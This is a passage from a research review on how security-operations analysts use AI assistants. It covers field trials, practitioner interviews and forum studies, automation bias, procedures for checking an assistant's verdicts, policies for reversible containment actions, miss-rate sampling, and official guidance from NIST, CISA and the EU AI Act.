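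| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Estimated time by hand | Later estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 min | 10–20 min | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 min | About 15 min, up to an hour if unfamiliar | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 min | 8 min if routine, 20–30 min if complex | 10 min per ticket |

A3's figures support a time saving of about half. A2 could have saved anything from almost nothing to half. A5 took more than twice as long as the estimate for a routine ticket, so the agent saved that analyst time only if most of the tickets were complex. The 30–50% range therefore depends heavily on estimates the analysts gave afterwards, and such estimates were often too high in Microsoft's trials.

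The errors bias the results in different directions. The clock kept running while an analyst dealt with another alert or went home for the night, so the measured times overstate the work involved. However, analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and may have picked those it handled well. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so some of the time saved could have come from less careful investigation.

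The earlier test by Banstola and colleagues is a more direct comparison. The two researchers who had built the agent processed eight real tickets, each once by hand and once with the agent. They reversed the order for half the tickets, because a second investigation of the same ticket is easier.

| Order | Average time by hand | Average time with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 15.9 min | 6.9 min |
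| With the agent first (4 tickets) | 10.4 min | 10.0 min |

The agent seemed to cut the time needed by more than half when the researchers worked by hand first, but it saved almost no time when they used the agent first. Averaging over all eight tickets largely cancels the advantage of whichever method came second and gives a saving of about 36%, slightly below the paper's figure of roughly 40%. This fits the later estimate, but eight tickets are very few, and the people who built the agent already knew how to use it well.

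The agent also saved less time when it could not do the difficult part. On one ticket, the researchers had to decode a message by hand because the agent's tools could not read it. They took almost 15 minutes with the agent, then about 10 minutes without it because they had already learned how to decode the message.

### Building and checking tools with practitioners

Hahn and colleagues used a similar approach at a multinational company, where two doctoral students spent six months with the security team in 2025. They built three tools with the analysts. One wrote database queries, another explained the likely cause of an incident, and the third found computers that had stopped sending data to the monitoring system. The tools retrieved the company's examples and procedures.

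The first version of the query tool worked poorly. Nearly all its examples came from the software supplier's website, and it could not read the details of an alert, so it filled its queries with generic or invented values. The researchers added a box for log data and asked analysts for queries they had used in real investigations. Analysts were too busy to write many of these down, and progress was slow until the SOC's director made it part of their work. Analysts then used the tool more often and found it less disruptive.

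Better queries also changed where analysts got their evidence. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues report in *Non-Disruptive Disruption* that analysts who could not write a suitable query would contact the affected employee and wait for a reply. One analyst valued the tool because it reduced the need to do this, which is a clear gain for routine alerts. In the Leeds incident, though, a phone call could establish whether the employee was in Portugal, while another search of the same logs might not.

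Hahn and colleagues report that analysts treated the tools' answers as provisional. The analysts considered whether they could quickly inspect an answer and compare it with what they knew, whether similar inputs produced similar answers, and whether the tool saved more work than it created. These are all sensible reasons to adopt a tool, but only the comparison with what analysts know tests whether a particular answer is right, because a tool can save work and still give the same wrong answer every time.

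The tool for explaining incidents instructed the model to cite the passages it used, list gaps in the data and write that information was unavailable instead of guessing, which could make its answers easier to check. The researchers did not measure how often the model followed these instructions or how many wrong answers analysts caught. When they compared models for the tool, one occasionally answered from its training instead of the retrieved documents.

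Some of the negotiation concerned what the tools could do. The company's AI governance team had not approved a model that could collect data from internal systems by itself, so analysts had to supply the third tool's data by hand. That tool was designed to draft emails to the owners of the missing computers, and a person would have to approve each email before it was sent.

Personal trust also helped the researchers. Early on, they could often get a request approved just by mentioning the employee who had introduced them to the company. Later, analysts dealt with them directly and asked for new features. This helped the researchers build tools that people wanted, but analysts who trusted the researchers may also have been more willing to trust the tools' answers.

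A month after the researchers left, two of the three analysts they contacted were still using the tools, mostly for help with something unfamiliar. One new recruit had used the incident tool regularly and began investigations with it for ideas on how to proceed. Banstola and colleagues, by contrast, had limited their agent to experienced analysts. Starting with the tool also means reading its explanation before making a decision, and a recruit has less experience to help them recognise a bad starting point.

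## What practitioners say in interviews and forums

Ticket records can show that an analyst kept an assistant's verdict, but not why. The analyst may have trusted it, been in a hurry or expected someone else to answer for a mistake. Interviews and online discussions reveal more about these reasons, although people may overstate how well they check.

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026: seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red-team testers and six managers. All had already used a language model. Each participant listed possible uses on a separate online board, to avoid influencing the others, then ranked them by impact and feasibility.

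### Tasks people hand over and tasks they keep

The interviews produced 15 uses in six areas. The table gives the main ones.

| Area | Uses | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Writing scripts and detection rules | Scripts saved time, but some rules mixed up details of different products |
| Detection | Finding anomalies in logs, recognising phishing | Anomaly detection was still only an idea, but one SOC had good results with emails its spam filter had missed |
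| Analysis | Triage, malware analysis, database queries | Built-in tools wrote useful queries, while ChatGPT often got them wrong |
| Response | Planning, carrying out actions, writing reports | One SOC moved report writing from a test into regular use during the study |
| Communication | Drafting messages to executives and customers | Most saw a modest benefit |
| Knowledge | Summarising threat reports, explaining unfamiliar logs, training new staff | Almost everyone found the summaries helpful |

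Participants generally ranked reports and summaries high on impact and feasibility. Most rejected language models for core decisions, such as when to raise an alert or what an incident means. One red-team tester objected that "you cannot roll the dice when generating alarms", since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Others complained that models lacked local knowledge. One manager's model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft.

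Practitioners disagreed about how much to automate. One analyst considered automated responses too risky, while another thought delay was more dangerous, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, which are triggered when one account signs in from two places too far apart for the user to have travelled between them in the time. The Portuguese sign-in in the Leeds incident could have triggered this kind of alert.

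An earlier study found almost the opposite division of work. For *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts, mostly senior managers. The experts were willing to leave monitoring and the analysis of large amounts of data to AI, but wanted people to communicate with stakeholders and fit decisions to the organisation. The results probably differ because Roch and colleagues asked about AI in general, which includes conventional detection models. Language models write well but are less predictable than those models.

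### From false alarms to missed attacks

Analysts have complained about false alarms for years. As participants in Thurner and colleagues' study gave language models more work, they began to worry more about attacks the models might dismiss. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," said the security chief who had automated the traveller alerts.

The phishing trial supports this worry, since wrong benign verdicts misled analysts far more clearly than wrong malicious ones. Most interviewees wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. But that would give analysts more harmless alerts to read, and assistants are attractive in large part because they reduce that work. A SOC that follows this advice has to set aside time for the extra reviews, or its analysts will be too busy to do them properly.

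### Why people stop checking

Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all of the interviews, and a few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. They gave seven causes:

- too little expertise to question a suggestion
- loss of practice in checking independently
- a gradual drift towards accepting answers uncritically
- time pressure
- exhaustion
- convincing explanations for wrong answers
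- a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine shares the decision

One manager said that people who find a model useful in daily life start to trust it at work too. According to the manager, they then skip one review after another until the model is making decisions that nobody meant to delegate to it.

Several of these causes have experimental support. The students in Skitka's experiment made more errors when they felt the aid had taken over responsibility, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people rely more on wrong answers. The evidence on expertise is less clear, since the less experienced analysts did better in the phishing trial. The interviewees also disagreed. Some thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that models help juniors most.

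The method partly explains the high rating for over-reliance. Thurner and colleagues asked participants to assess five risks, including over-reliance, whose definition mentioned the loss of human oversight. Participants had raised their own concerns before seeing the list, but a different list could have produced a different ranking.

### Safeguards people recommend and safeguards they use

Most participants recommended that a person verify a model's output before anyone acts on it, and some said they normally do this. Others suggested requiring two people to approve a decision or having a second model check the first. Similar measures have done poorly in tests. Working with a partner did not reduce errors in Skitka's simulator, and self-review made results worse in ALERT-BENCH.

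Participants also wanted models to give reasons and sources. Two of them doubted that this would help, because citations can be unreliable and a model can produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Another participant hoped that more accurate models would solve the problem, since over-reliance does no harm if the model never makes mistakes. But unless a model is perfect, greater accuracy may make its remaining mistakes harder to catch, because people would have less reason to check.

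The gap between advice and practice was widest for retrieval. Almost every participant mentioned it as a way to reduce invented answers, but only one reported using it. Some may have used it unknowingly, because products such as Security Copilot retrieve information in the background. Still, the complaint that models are "too generic" probably applies mainly to chatbots with no access to a SOC's records, so it is weaker evidence about assistants that can look up records such as last night's backup schedule.

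Many participants recommended fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on their own data, but none had done so because they lacked the data, money or expertise. Many also blamed their own organisations for poor answers, because their security products did not work together and the model could not access some of their data. This seems plausible given how often missing records ruined answers in the technical tests, but the participants were experts in security, not in language models. One engineer who used a model daily admitted not really understanding how it worked.

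Many expected to adopt the tools anyway because they felt that attackers and competitors were moving quickly and that their own SOCs could not wait. Thurner and colleagues fear that this pressure will bring models into SOCs before adequate safeguards exist. Survey figures fit that concern. According to OODA Loop's *The best defense against AI attacks*, 78% of practitioners in a 2026 SANS survey of 536 people reported active use of AI in their security strategy, up from half a year earlier. In the same survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats.

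### What forum users gain and why some refuse

Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 posts that people wrote without prompting from researchers between December 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all came from Reddit's main cybersecurity forum.

Of the 410 posts that mentioned a tool, 60% referred to general-purpose models and 44% to security products. ChatGPT appeared in 90 posts and Security Copilot in 40, while no other security product appeared in more than ten. Triage and incident response made up the largest share of the discussion of possible uses, at 43%. But in posts about uses already adopted, these tasks accounted for only 18%, behind scripts and queries (28%) and reports (26%). An analyst can test a script or compare a report with their own notes, so mistakes in this work are easier to find.

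The next table counts the opinions by subject.

| Subject | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

Practitioners liked having a model explain cryptic logs, add context to alerts and filter out false alarms. One senior analyst reported that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two. Another practitioner said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Nobody checked either figure, but they suggest how much a tool's value depends on the time needed to verify its output.

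Forum users described several ways of keeping control. Some gave a model logs or a timeline, asked what might have happened and drew their own conclusions. Others let it investigate an alert and suggest an action, which a person had to approve. One team let the model resolve noisy, low-impact alerts and looked only at those it marked as unusual, much like Bono's policy of closing benign verdicts without review. Only five posts described full automation of routine work. In one, a security chief's system could isolate computers and disable accounts.

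The people who refused had several reasons. In 20 posts, they or their organisations had tried a product and rejected it, mostly because it performed poorly or cost too much. In 11, they preferred conventional automation, which is cheaper and gives the same result every time. Ten posts described company restrictions, usually to protect confidential data, and nine expressed a general dislike of AI.

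Use seems to have become more common. Of the posts that showed whether the writer had adopted a tool, active users wrote 27% in the year to September 2024 and 58% in the following 11 months. The earlier figure comes from only 26 posts, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### Who answers for a mistake

If an assistant wrongly clears the Leeds mailbox and a supplier's payment goes to a criminal, someone has to explain why. One security chief in Thurner and colleagues' study asked whether that person should be the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor, and added that customers "want accountability". In six posts in the forum study, users argued that organisations would always need a person to take responsibility for decisions with legal or financial consequences.

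In practice, the analyst is often the one responsible. Banstola and colleagues state that the person who closes a ticket bears responsibility even if the AI supplied wrong information, and conclude that analysts are unlikely to accept its output without verifying it. However, the interviewees' experience suggests that an analyst can be formally responsible for a decision and still feel that the machine made it.

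Holding analysts responsible also does little good if they have no time to check the AI's output. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, an article on a survey by the professional association ISC2, reports that many practitioners feel pressure to act on AI output they do not fully understand. It argues that employers who hold analysts responsible should give them the authority, training and time to overrule AI. Staff may not know what rules exist. SANS's AI survey found that 50% of leaders but only 36% of practitioners reported a formal programme for managing AI risk.

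### Whether juniors will still learn to check

Analysts traditionally learn the job by doing triage. In 28 of the forum posts, practitioners named first-line work as the most exposed to AI. One described a company that had dismissed all eight of its first-line analysts, although conventional automated playbooks had taken over most of their work before an AI tool took over the rest.

Nath and colleagues see a circular problem, in that supervising an assistant requires experience that people gain by doing the work the assistant now does. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, that automated systems were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors could not be expected to have. One of Thurner and colleagues' analysts made the same point by asking how many people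 can still read a paper map.

The Florida field study partly supports this argument. Analysts there knew from experience how common harmless tunnels were on their campus. Analysts gain this kind of experience by handling routine alerts, the work that seems most suitable for automation.

Others expect juniors to learn in new ways. An opinion article from ISC2 (2026) predicts that juniors will supervise models, validate outputs and run simulations, with more formal training and mentoring from senior staff. Some employers already use models to teach. The security chief with 150,000 colleagues reported much faster onboarding with an AI assistant that wrote training material and tested new employees. An engineer at another organisation was pleased that juniors could consult a searchable knowledge base instead of interrupting senior staff. That frees time for harder work, but juniors could also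 lose some of the mentoring that the ISC2 article describes as essential.

Both sides therefore accept that people need skill to validate an assistant's work, but they disagree about whether someone can acquire it without years of routine triage. The survey SecureWorld describes does not settle this, since 56% said AI had reduced the need for traditional entry-level roles, 53% said it was creating new ones, and both figures reflect opinions about jobs rather than measured ability.

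Measured evidence from security is almost entirely missing:

- *EduSOC* (2026) describes a simulated SOC with AI helpers for students. Some found that the helpers guided their searches, while others received vague or inconsistent answers. This feedback does not show how much they learned.
- *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) centres on one beginner learning to solve security puzzles with an AI agent, who was also one of the researchers.
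- *Automated but Atrophied?* (2025) contrasts students who rely too much on AI with professionals who use it well, but only proposes a study to compare them.

Trials in which beginners do better with an assistant measure performance while the assistant is available, so they don't fill the gap in evidence on skill loss. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In a study of clinicians who had worked with AI for several months, the share of colonoscopies in which they found a precancerous growth without its help fell from about 28% to 22%. Researchers could test for the same effect in a SOC by having junior analysts investigate old incidents unaided, before and after six months with an assistant, and comparing them with juniors who had worked without one.

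### Where stated caution matches behaviour

Practitioners' accounts of which tasks they delegate agree fairly well with the records. The queries that Singh and colleagues studied contained few requests for a decision, though the model had no access to company data. The analysts in Florida often overruled the agent's alarms, which fits practitioners' descriptions of themselves as cautious.

Practitioners' accounts match the evidence much less well for missed attacks, the error they say they fear most. The Florida analysts accepted every benign verdict, and in the phishing trial, nearly half of the analysts who had the agent missed an attack that it had wrongly cleared. Practitioners seem right to worry about missed attacks but too confident that human review will catch them.

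Forum users and survey respondents also give different impressions of autonomy. Full automation appeared in only five forum posts, yet 30% of the leaders in Strike48's survey reported high or full autonomy for their agents. Managers may know about systems that analysts rarely discuss, or may use a looser definition of autonomy. The word "use" is also ambiguous, because people can use a chatbot every day without their organisation having built AI into its defences. In *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026), eight of 14 survey respondents used AI tools daily, while the six interviewees described AI in their threat-intelligence work as limited to experiments.

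### Who takes part and who stays silent

Thurner and colleagues found participants through their own contacts, LinkedIn and recommendations, and excluded three people who had never used a language model. Most participants were from Western Europe, and all of them spent more than an hour discussing the subject unpaid. The study therefore cannot show how many SOCs avoid language models, and its participants were probably more interested in them than most analysts are. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have exaggerated how carefully they check.

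Reddit posts are written without an interviewer, but they have other problems as evidence. Nath and colleagues could not verify anyone's job, so some posters may have been students or people who sell these products. Reddit users also tend to be more interested in new technology than other practitioners, and people with strong opinions about a tool are more likely to post than those who find it merely adequate.

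In Microsoft's trial of Security Copilot, 97% of professionals wanted to use it again, but only eight of the 33 opinions about it in the forum study were positive. If dissatisfied customers were five times as likely to post as satisfied ones, those 33 opinions would be consistent with about 62% of customers being satisfied. The trial participants also did not have to pay for the product, whereas one forum user complained that even light use could cost as much as a full-time employee.

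## How to check an assistant's guidance during an incident

Telling people to verify a machine's advice does little by itself. In Skitka's flight simulator study, the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference. Analysts also need to know what to open, what to look for and when to stop checking. The procedure below has separate checks for facts from telemetry, claims from documents, verdicts and recommended actions.

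### A check for each kind of output

The last column shows whether each check comes from tests in security work, from research in other fields, or from judgement alone. The times are rough estimates for an analyst who knows the systems.

| Output | Check | Time | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Read the raw alert and note a first judgement before opening the answer | 1 min | Borrowed from an experiment on choosing ingredients |
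| Fact from telemetry | Open the original record and confirm the account, machine and time | 2 min | Borrowed from an experiment on factual questions |
| Claim from a document | Check the date, the version and whether the passage supports the claim | 2 min | Untested judgement |
| Verdict | Look for evidence against it | 4 min | Tested in security work, in one small experiment |
| Verdict | Ask what the assistant did not search, and search there | 5 min | Untested judgement |
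| Recommended action | Ask what it would break, whether someone can undo it and who must approve it | 1 min | Untested judgement |

The full set of checks takes about 15 minutes per alert. For the 48 flagged alerts in the earlier example, that comes to 12 hours a day, which two analysts could manage. The 952 alerts that the assistant judged harmless would take 238 hours, so a SOC can check only some of them.

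When the assistant states a fact, the analyst confirms which account it refers to, because two employees may have similar names. Networks reassign addresses, so the computer that has an address now may not be the one that had it during the attack. Times can also be misread, because many logs use Coordinated Universal Time, which is an hour behind the clock in Leeds in summer. The evidence for this check is indirect, because Kim and colleagues tested sources for factual answers, not log records.

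A document's age alone is a poor guide to its accuracy, since a three-year-old playbook may still be right and one from last month may be wrong if the company has since changed its mail system. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) recommends reviewing security plans periodically and whenever they need significant improvement, but an analyst can't assume during an incident that anyone has done so.

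An analyst can test the assistant's verdict by thinking of the most plausible alternative and looking for a record that would support it. The alternative might be a business trip if the assistant calls a sign-in malicious, or a stolen password if it calls the sign-in harmless. Counterfactual explanations did well in Rajhans's experiment, but participants did not have to think of the alternative themselves.

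Closing an alert should require stronger evidence than escalating it. The ALERT-BENCH design with the lowest miss rate followed this rule, although the attack alerts in that test had little variety. Before closing an alert, an analyst should have evidence that the activity was harmless, such as a travel booking that matches the sign-in, and not just a search that found nothing.

Searching for missing evidence takes longest because the assistant's answer doesn't show what it omits. NIST recommends looking for signs of compromise, including ways for the attacker to keep access, on both known targets and other likely ones. It warns that a superficial search may let an attack continue unnoticed elsewhere. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) notes that logs are commonly missing from domain controllers, the servers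 that manage accounts on a Windows network, and that this can hide an attacker's movement between computers. If nobody collected the relevant log, the analyst should record the gap and leave the question open.

When a check finds a mistake, the analyst should write down what was wrong. Albanese and colleagues want analysts to give the assistant these reasons, and they propose using the corrections to improve it.

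### The Leeds incident worked through

The analyst opens the Leeds incident at 09:10. As before, the assistant flags the account as probably compromised, cites the company's playbook and recommends ending the sessions, disabling the rule and resetting the password.

| Start | What the analyst does | What the analyst finds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Reads the two raw alerts | Enough to note "probably malicious" | 1 min |
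| 09:11 | Opens the sign-in and mail-rule records | The account and times match, and the computer is new to this account | 2 min |
| 09:13 | Considers the recommended actions and carries them out | All three are easy to recover from, and the playbook lets an analyst take them alone | 2 min |
| 09:15 | Checks the playbook's date and text | It is older than the company's second login check | 2 min |
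| 09:17 | Searches the log of changes to login methods | Someone registered a new phone at 08:47, so the analyst removes it | 5 min |
| 09:22 | Phones the employee | The employee is in Leeds and did not create the rule | 4 min |

The recommendation was sound, and the analyst acted on it after only three minutes of checking and briefly considering the consequences. If the employee had been in Lisbon on business, the mistake would have meant a new password and a few minutes' work for them. The analyst disabled the rule instead of deleting it, which preserved the evidence and made the step easy to reverse.

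The playbook's date was the clue that it lacked a step for removing an attacker's phone, because it was written before the company had a second login check. Comparing the assistant's quotation with the playbook would not have revealed this, since the quotation was accurate.

That led the analyst to the log of login methods, which the assistant could not search. If the company lets staff reset a forgotten password by phone, the criminal could have used the new phone to get back in. An analyst who accepted the whole answer at once might have ended the sessions four minutes sooner, but would have left the new phone registered as a login method.

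The analyst called the employee on the number in the staff directory, because the criminal could have answered an email or changed the number in the employee's signature. The call gave the best evidence of whether the verdict was right, but the analyst made it last because an unanswered call would have delayed containment.

The criminal's sessions lasted 34 minutes, from 08:41 to 09:15. If the analyst had finished every check before acting, the sessions would have lasted 45 minutes. But 29 of the 34 minutes passed before anyone opened the incident, so reducing the time it spent in the queue would have shortened the sessions far more than checking faster.

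### Which actions can come before the full check

An action is reversible if someone can undo it quickly without lasting damage. Signing a user out and disabling a mail rule are reversible. Wiping a computer, deleting messages and telling customers about a breach are not. Shutting down a computer can destroy evidence in its memory, even though someone can switch it back on.

Let p be the probability that the incident is a real attack, D the cost of the disruption if it is not, and H the extra harm an attacker would do while the analyst finishes the checks. Acting first has the lower expected cost when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D, which gives

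p > D / (D + H)

This has the same form as Chowdhury and Tanvir's threshold for escalating an alert, but with disruption in place of a false alarm and delay in place of a missed attack. Suppose the attacker has a 5% chance of causing a £20,000 loss during the wait. H is then £1,000. The other costs in the table are also invented.

| Action | Cost if there is no attack | Act first if the chance of an attack exceeds |
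|---|---|---|
| End the sessions and disable the rule | £20 | 2% |
| Lock a finance account on the day of a payment deadline | £500 | 33% |
| Shut down the payment system | £50,000 | 98% |

In the earlier example, 17% of flagged alerts were attacks. A flag alone would therefore justify ending the sessions, but not locking the account.

A prompt review reduces D. A mistaken lock that an analyst lifts after 15 minutes does much less harm than one that lasts until the next morning. NIST suggests considering how long a containment measure will last. It distinguishes between emergency workarounds that someone must remove within hours, temporary ones that can stay for two weeks, and permanent solutions.

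The harm an action can cause depends on the system it affects. Disconnecting an office laptop for ten minutes is a nuisance, but doing the same to a hospital system could harm a patient. A list of approved actions should therefore include the systems they apply to and who can approve exceptions. For a shared service, the approver would normally be its owner or a senior manager.

Some organisations delay containment to watch the attacker. That decision needs approval too. NIST advises the response team to discuss it with the legal department first, because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems in the meantime.

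Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels of AI autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous, and a human role for each. The level depends on the task's complexity, its importance to the business and how much trust the decision requires. They demonstrate the framework in a simulated SOC, so it offers a way to choose a level but is not evidence about which level is safe.

### When attacks move faster than approval

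Even a three-minute check can come too late. In ReliaQuest's 2026 report on the previous year's attacks, the fastest spread to another system took four minutes and the fastest data theft took six. If an alert waits ten minutes in a queue, no analyst can stop attacks like these in time. AI agents can now carry out many steps of an attack without a person choosing each one, so attackers who use them may move even faster. Attackers can also strike at 3 a.m., when a small SOC may have nobody on duty.

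Requiring approval before action also does little to catch the error that worries practitioners most, which is judging a real attack benign. An assistant usually recommends no containment after a benign verdict, so the approval step gives nobody a reason to check it. Assistants recommend containment when they judge an alert malicious, and analysts in Florida and in the phishing trial often questioned those verdicts. Correcting the wrong ones prevents needless disruption.

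This is a strong case against requiring approval for every action, but speed is not always the problem. A few more minutes of checking would have made no difference to the theft of documents from the US Democratic National Committee, an attack that lasted 11 months. Albanese and colleagues' timeline shows that Russian intelligence gained access in July 2015. The FBI contacted an IT contractor that September, the contractor discovered unusual activity the following April, and the clean-up took place in June 2016.

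The best compromise is for managers and system owners to agree in advance which reversible actions software may take, for which alerts and on which systems. An analyst then reviews each action soon after the software takes it. If nobody reviews an action within, say, 15 minutes, the software should alert someone else and keep any block in place.

In Leeds, software with this permission could have ended the sessions and disabled the rule at 08:54, a minute after the rule appeared. The criminal would have had 13 minutes instead of 34. The new phone the criminal registered at 08:47 would still have been there, so a person would still have had to look for it.

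Each policy carries its own risks.

| Policy | Main risks |
|---|---|
| A person approves every action | The attack spreads while the alert waits, and a busy analyst may approve without looking |
| Software takes reversible actions and a person reviews them promptly | Legitimate users lose access, attackers may trigger lockouts on purpose, and reviews may slip when the SOC is busy |
| Software takes any action by itself | A wrong verdict could stop a critical service or destroy evidence before anyone notices |

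If each of the 48 flagged alerts in the earlier example concerned a different user, automatic sign-outs would interrupt 40 legitimate users a day to stop eight attacks. They would not stop the two attacks that the assistant had marked as harmless.

### Measuring missed attacks by sampling closed alerts

A SOC can estimate how many attacks it misses by re-examining a random sample of the alerts it has closed as benign. The reviewer should work from the original records without seeing the earlier verdicts, and should do so within days, before systems overwrite their logs.

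Let m be the miss rate, here the share of benign closures that were really attacks. The probability that a random sample of n closures includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − m)^n

For a 95% chance of including one when m is 1%, the sample needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

or 299 closures after rounding up. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 50 hours, or roughly four hours a week for three months.

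This assumes that the reviewer recognises every attack in the sample. In the phishing trial, analysts working without the agent missed 17% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared. If reviewers missed the same share, the sample would have to grow to 360.

A 1% miss rate can be disastrous. In the earlier example, 1% of all alerts were malicious, so an assistant that closed every alert as harmless would have a miss rate of exactly 1%. The assistant in the example wrongly cleared two of 952 alerts, or about 0.2%. At that rate, the SOC would have to review about 1,425 closures to have a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake, so finding none in a sample of 299 is weak reassurance.

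A SOC can learn more from the same hours of review by sampling some groups of alerts more heavily, such as those involving accounts that can approve payments and those for which the assistant's searches returned nothing. It should still choose alerts at random within each group and include some from every group. It can then estimate its overall miss rate by weighting each group's result by that group's share of all closures.

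### Testing the checks with seeded errors

Sampling takes a long time because attacks are rare. Seeding errors is faster, but it only measures how often analysts notice when the assistant is wrong. The SOC can take old incidents with known outcomes and replace some correct verdicts with false ones, each with a plausible explanation, as Bono did in the phishing trial. Most of the seeded errors should label attacks as benign, since those misled analysts the most.

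Analysts should know that the SOC runs these exercises, but not which cases contain errors. They may check more carefully when they know they are in an exercise, so results from old incidents may overstate how well they check guidance in the live queue.

Small samples can be misleading here too. If analysts catch 11 of 20 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 32% to 77%. If they catch 55 of 100, the range narrows to 45% to 65%. A SOC should therefore pool results across the team instead of ranking individuals on a few cases each.

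Together, the two methods can separate a bad assistant from bad checking, which reuse rates could not do in the Florida study. If p is again the chance that a benign verdict is wrong and c the chance that the analyst catches the error, then for small values of p

m ≈ p × (1 − c)

Suppose sampling gives a miss rate of 0.5% and analysts catch half of the seeded errors. The assistant's benign verdicts are then wrong about 1% of the time. If better checking raised the catch rate to 80%, the miss rate would fall to about 0.2% with the same assistant.

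These results should appear beside response times, as in the following invented report.

| | Before the assistant changed | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to containment | 40 min | 28 min |
| Seeded errors caught | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Attacks found in 300 sampled closures | 1 | 4 |
| Containment actions reversed as mistakes | 5 | 6 |

The second and third rows suggest that analysts may have become faster by checking less, although the first row alone would make the change look successful. Either difference could be due to chance, so the SOC would need to run more exercises with a larger sample before deciding.

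### What official guidance recommends

NIST recommends a preliminary review of each new incident report to verify that an incident has occurred, followed by an estimate of its severity and urgency. It also advises against handling incidents in order of arrival. Priority could instead depend on factors such as the importance of the affected system, the stage of the attack and how easily the organisation could recover.

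NIST recommends that incident handlers be able to choose containment actions themselves, either instead of automatic measures or in addition to them. It only asks organisations to consider the automatic measures, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. Pre-approved containment actions fit this advice as long as analysts can override them.

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions, strict limits on what agents can access, gradual deployment and continuous monitoring. The guidance covers agents in general, so each SOC has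 to decide which of its actions count as high-impact. Shutting down a payment system clearly counts, but ending one user's sessions probably does not.

The EU's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of this bias, override the systems' output and stop them safely.

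Most SOC assistants will probably fall outside this rule. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems used solely for cybersecurity from the high-risk category for critical infrastructure. For example, software that monitors an electricity grid's operating data to support shutdown decisions can be high-risk, but software that monitors the grid's computer network for attackers is not. The guidelines are still a draft, but they base this distinction on a recital in the Act. A product that also had another use on the high-risk list, such as recognising emotions in customers' voices, would need a separate assessment.

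Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety law. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

The Act already places a milder duty on SOCs that use AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. They must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with the system. Before the July regulation softened this duty, organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

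*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, argues that Article 14 focuses too much on providers and does too little to address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Skitka's results are consistent with this, since teaching students about automation errors did not reduce their errors of omission.
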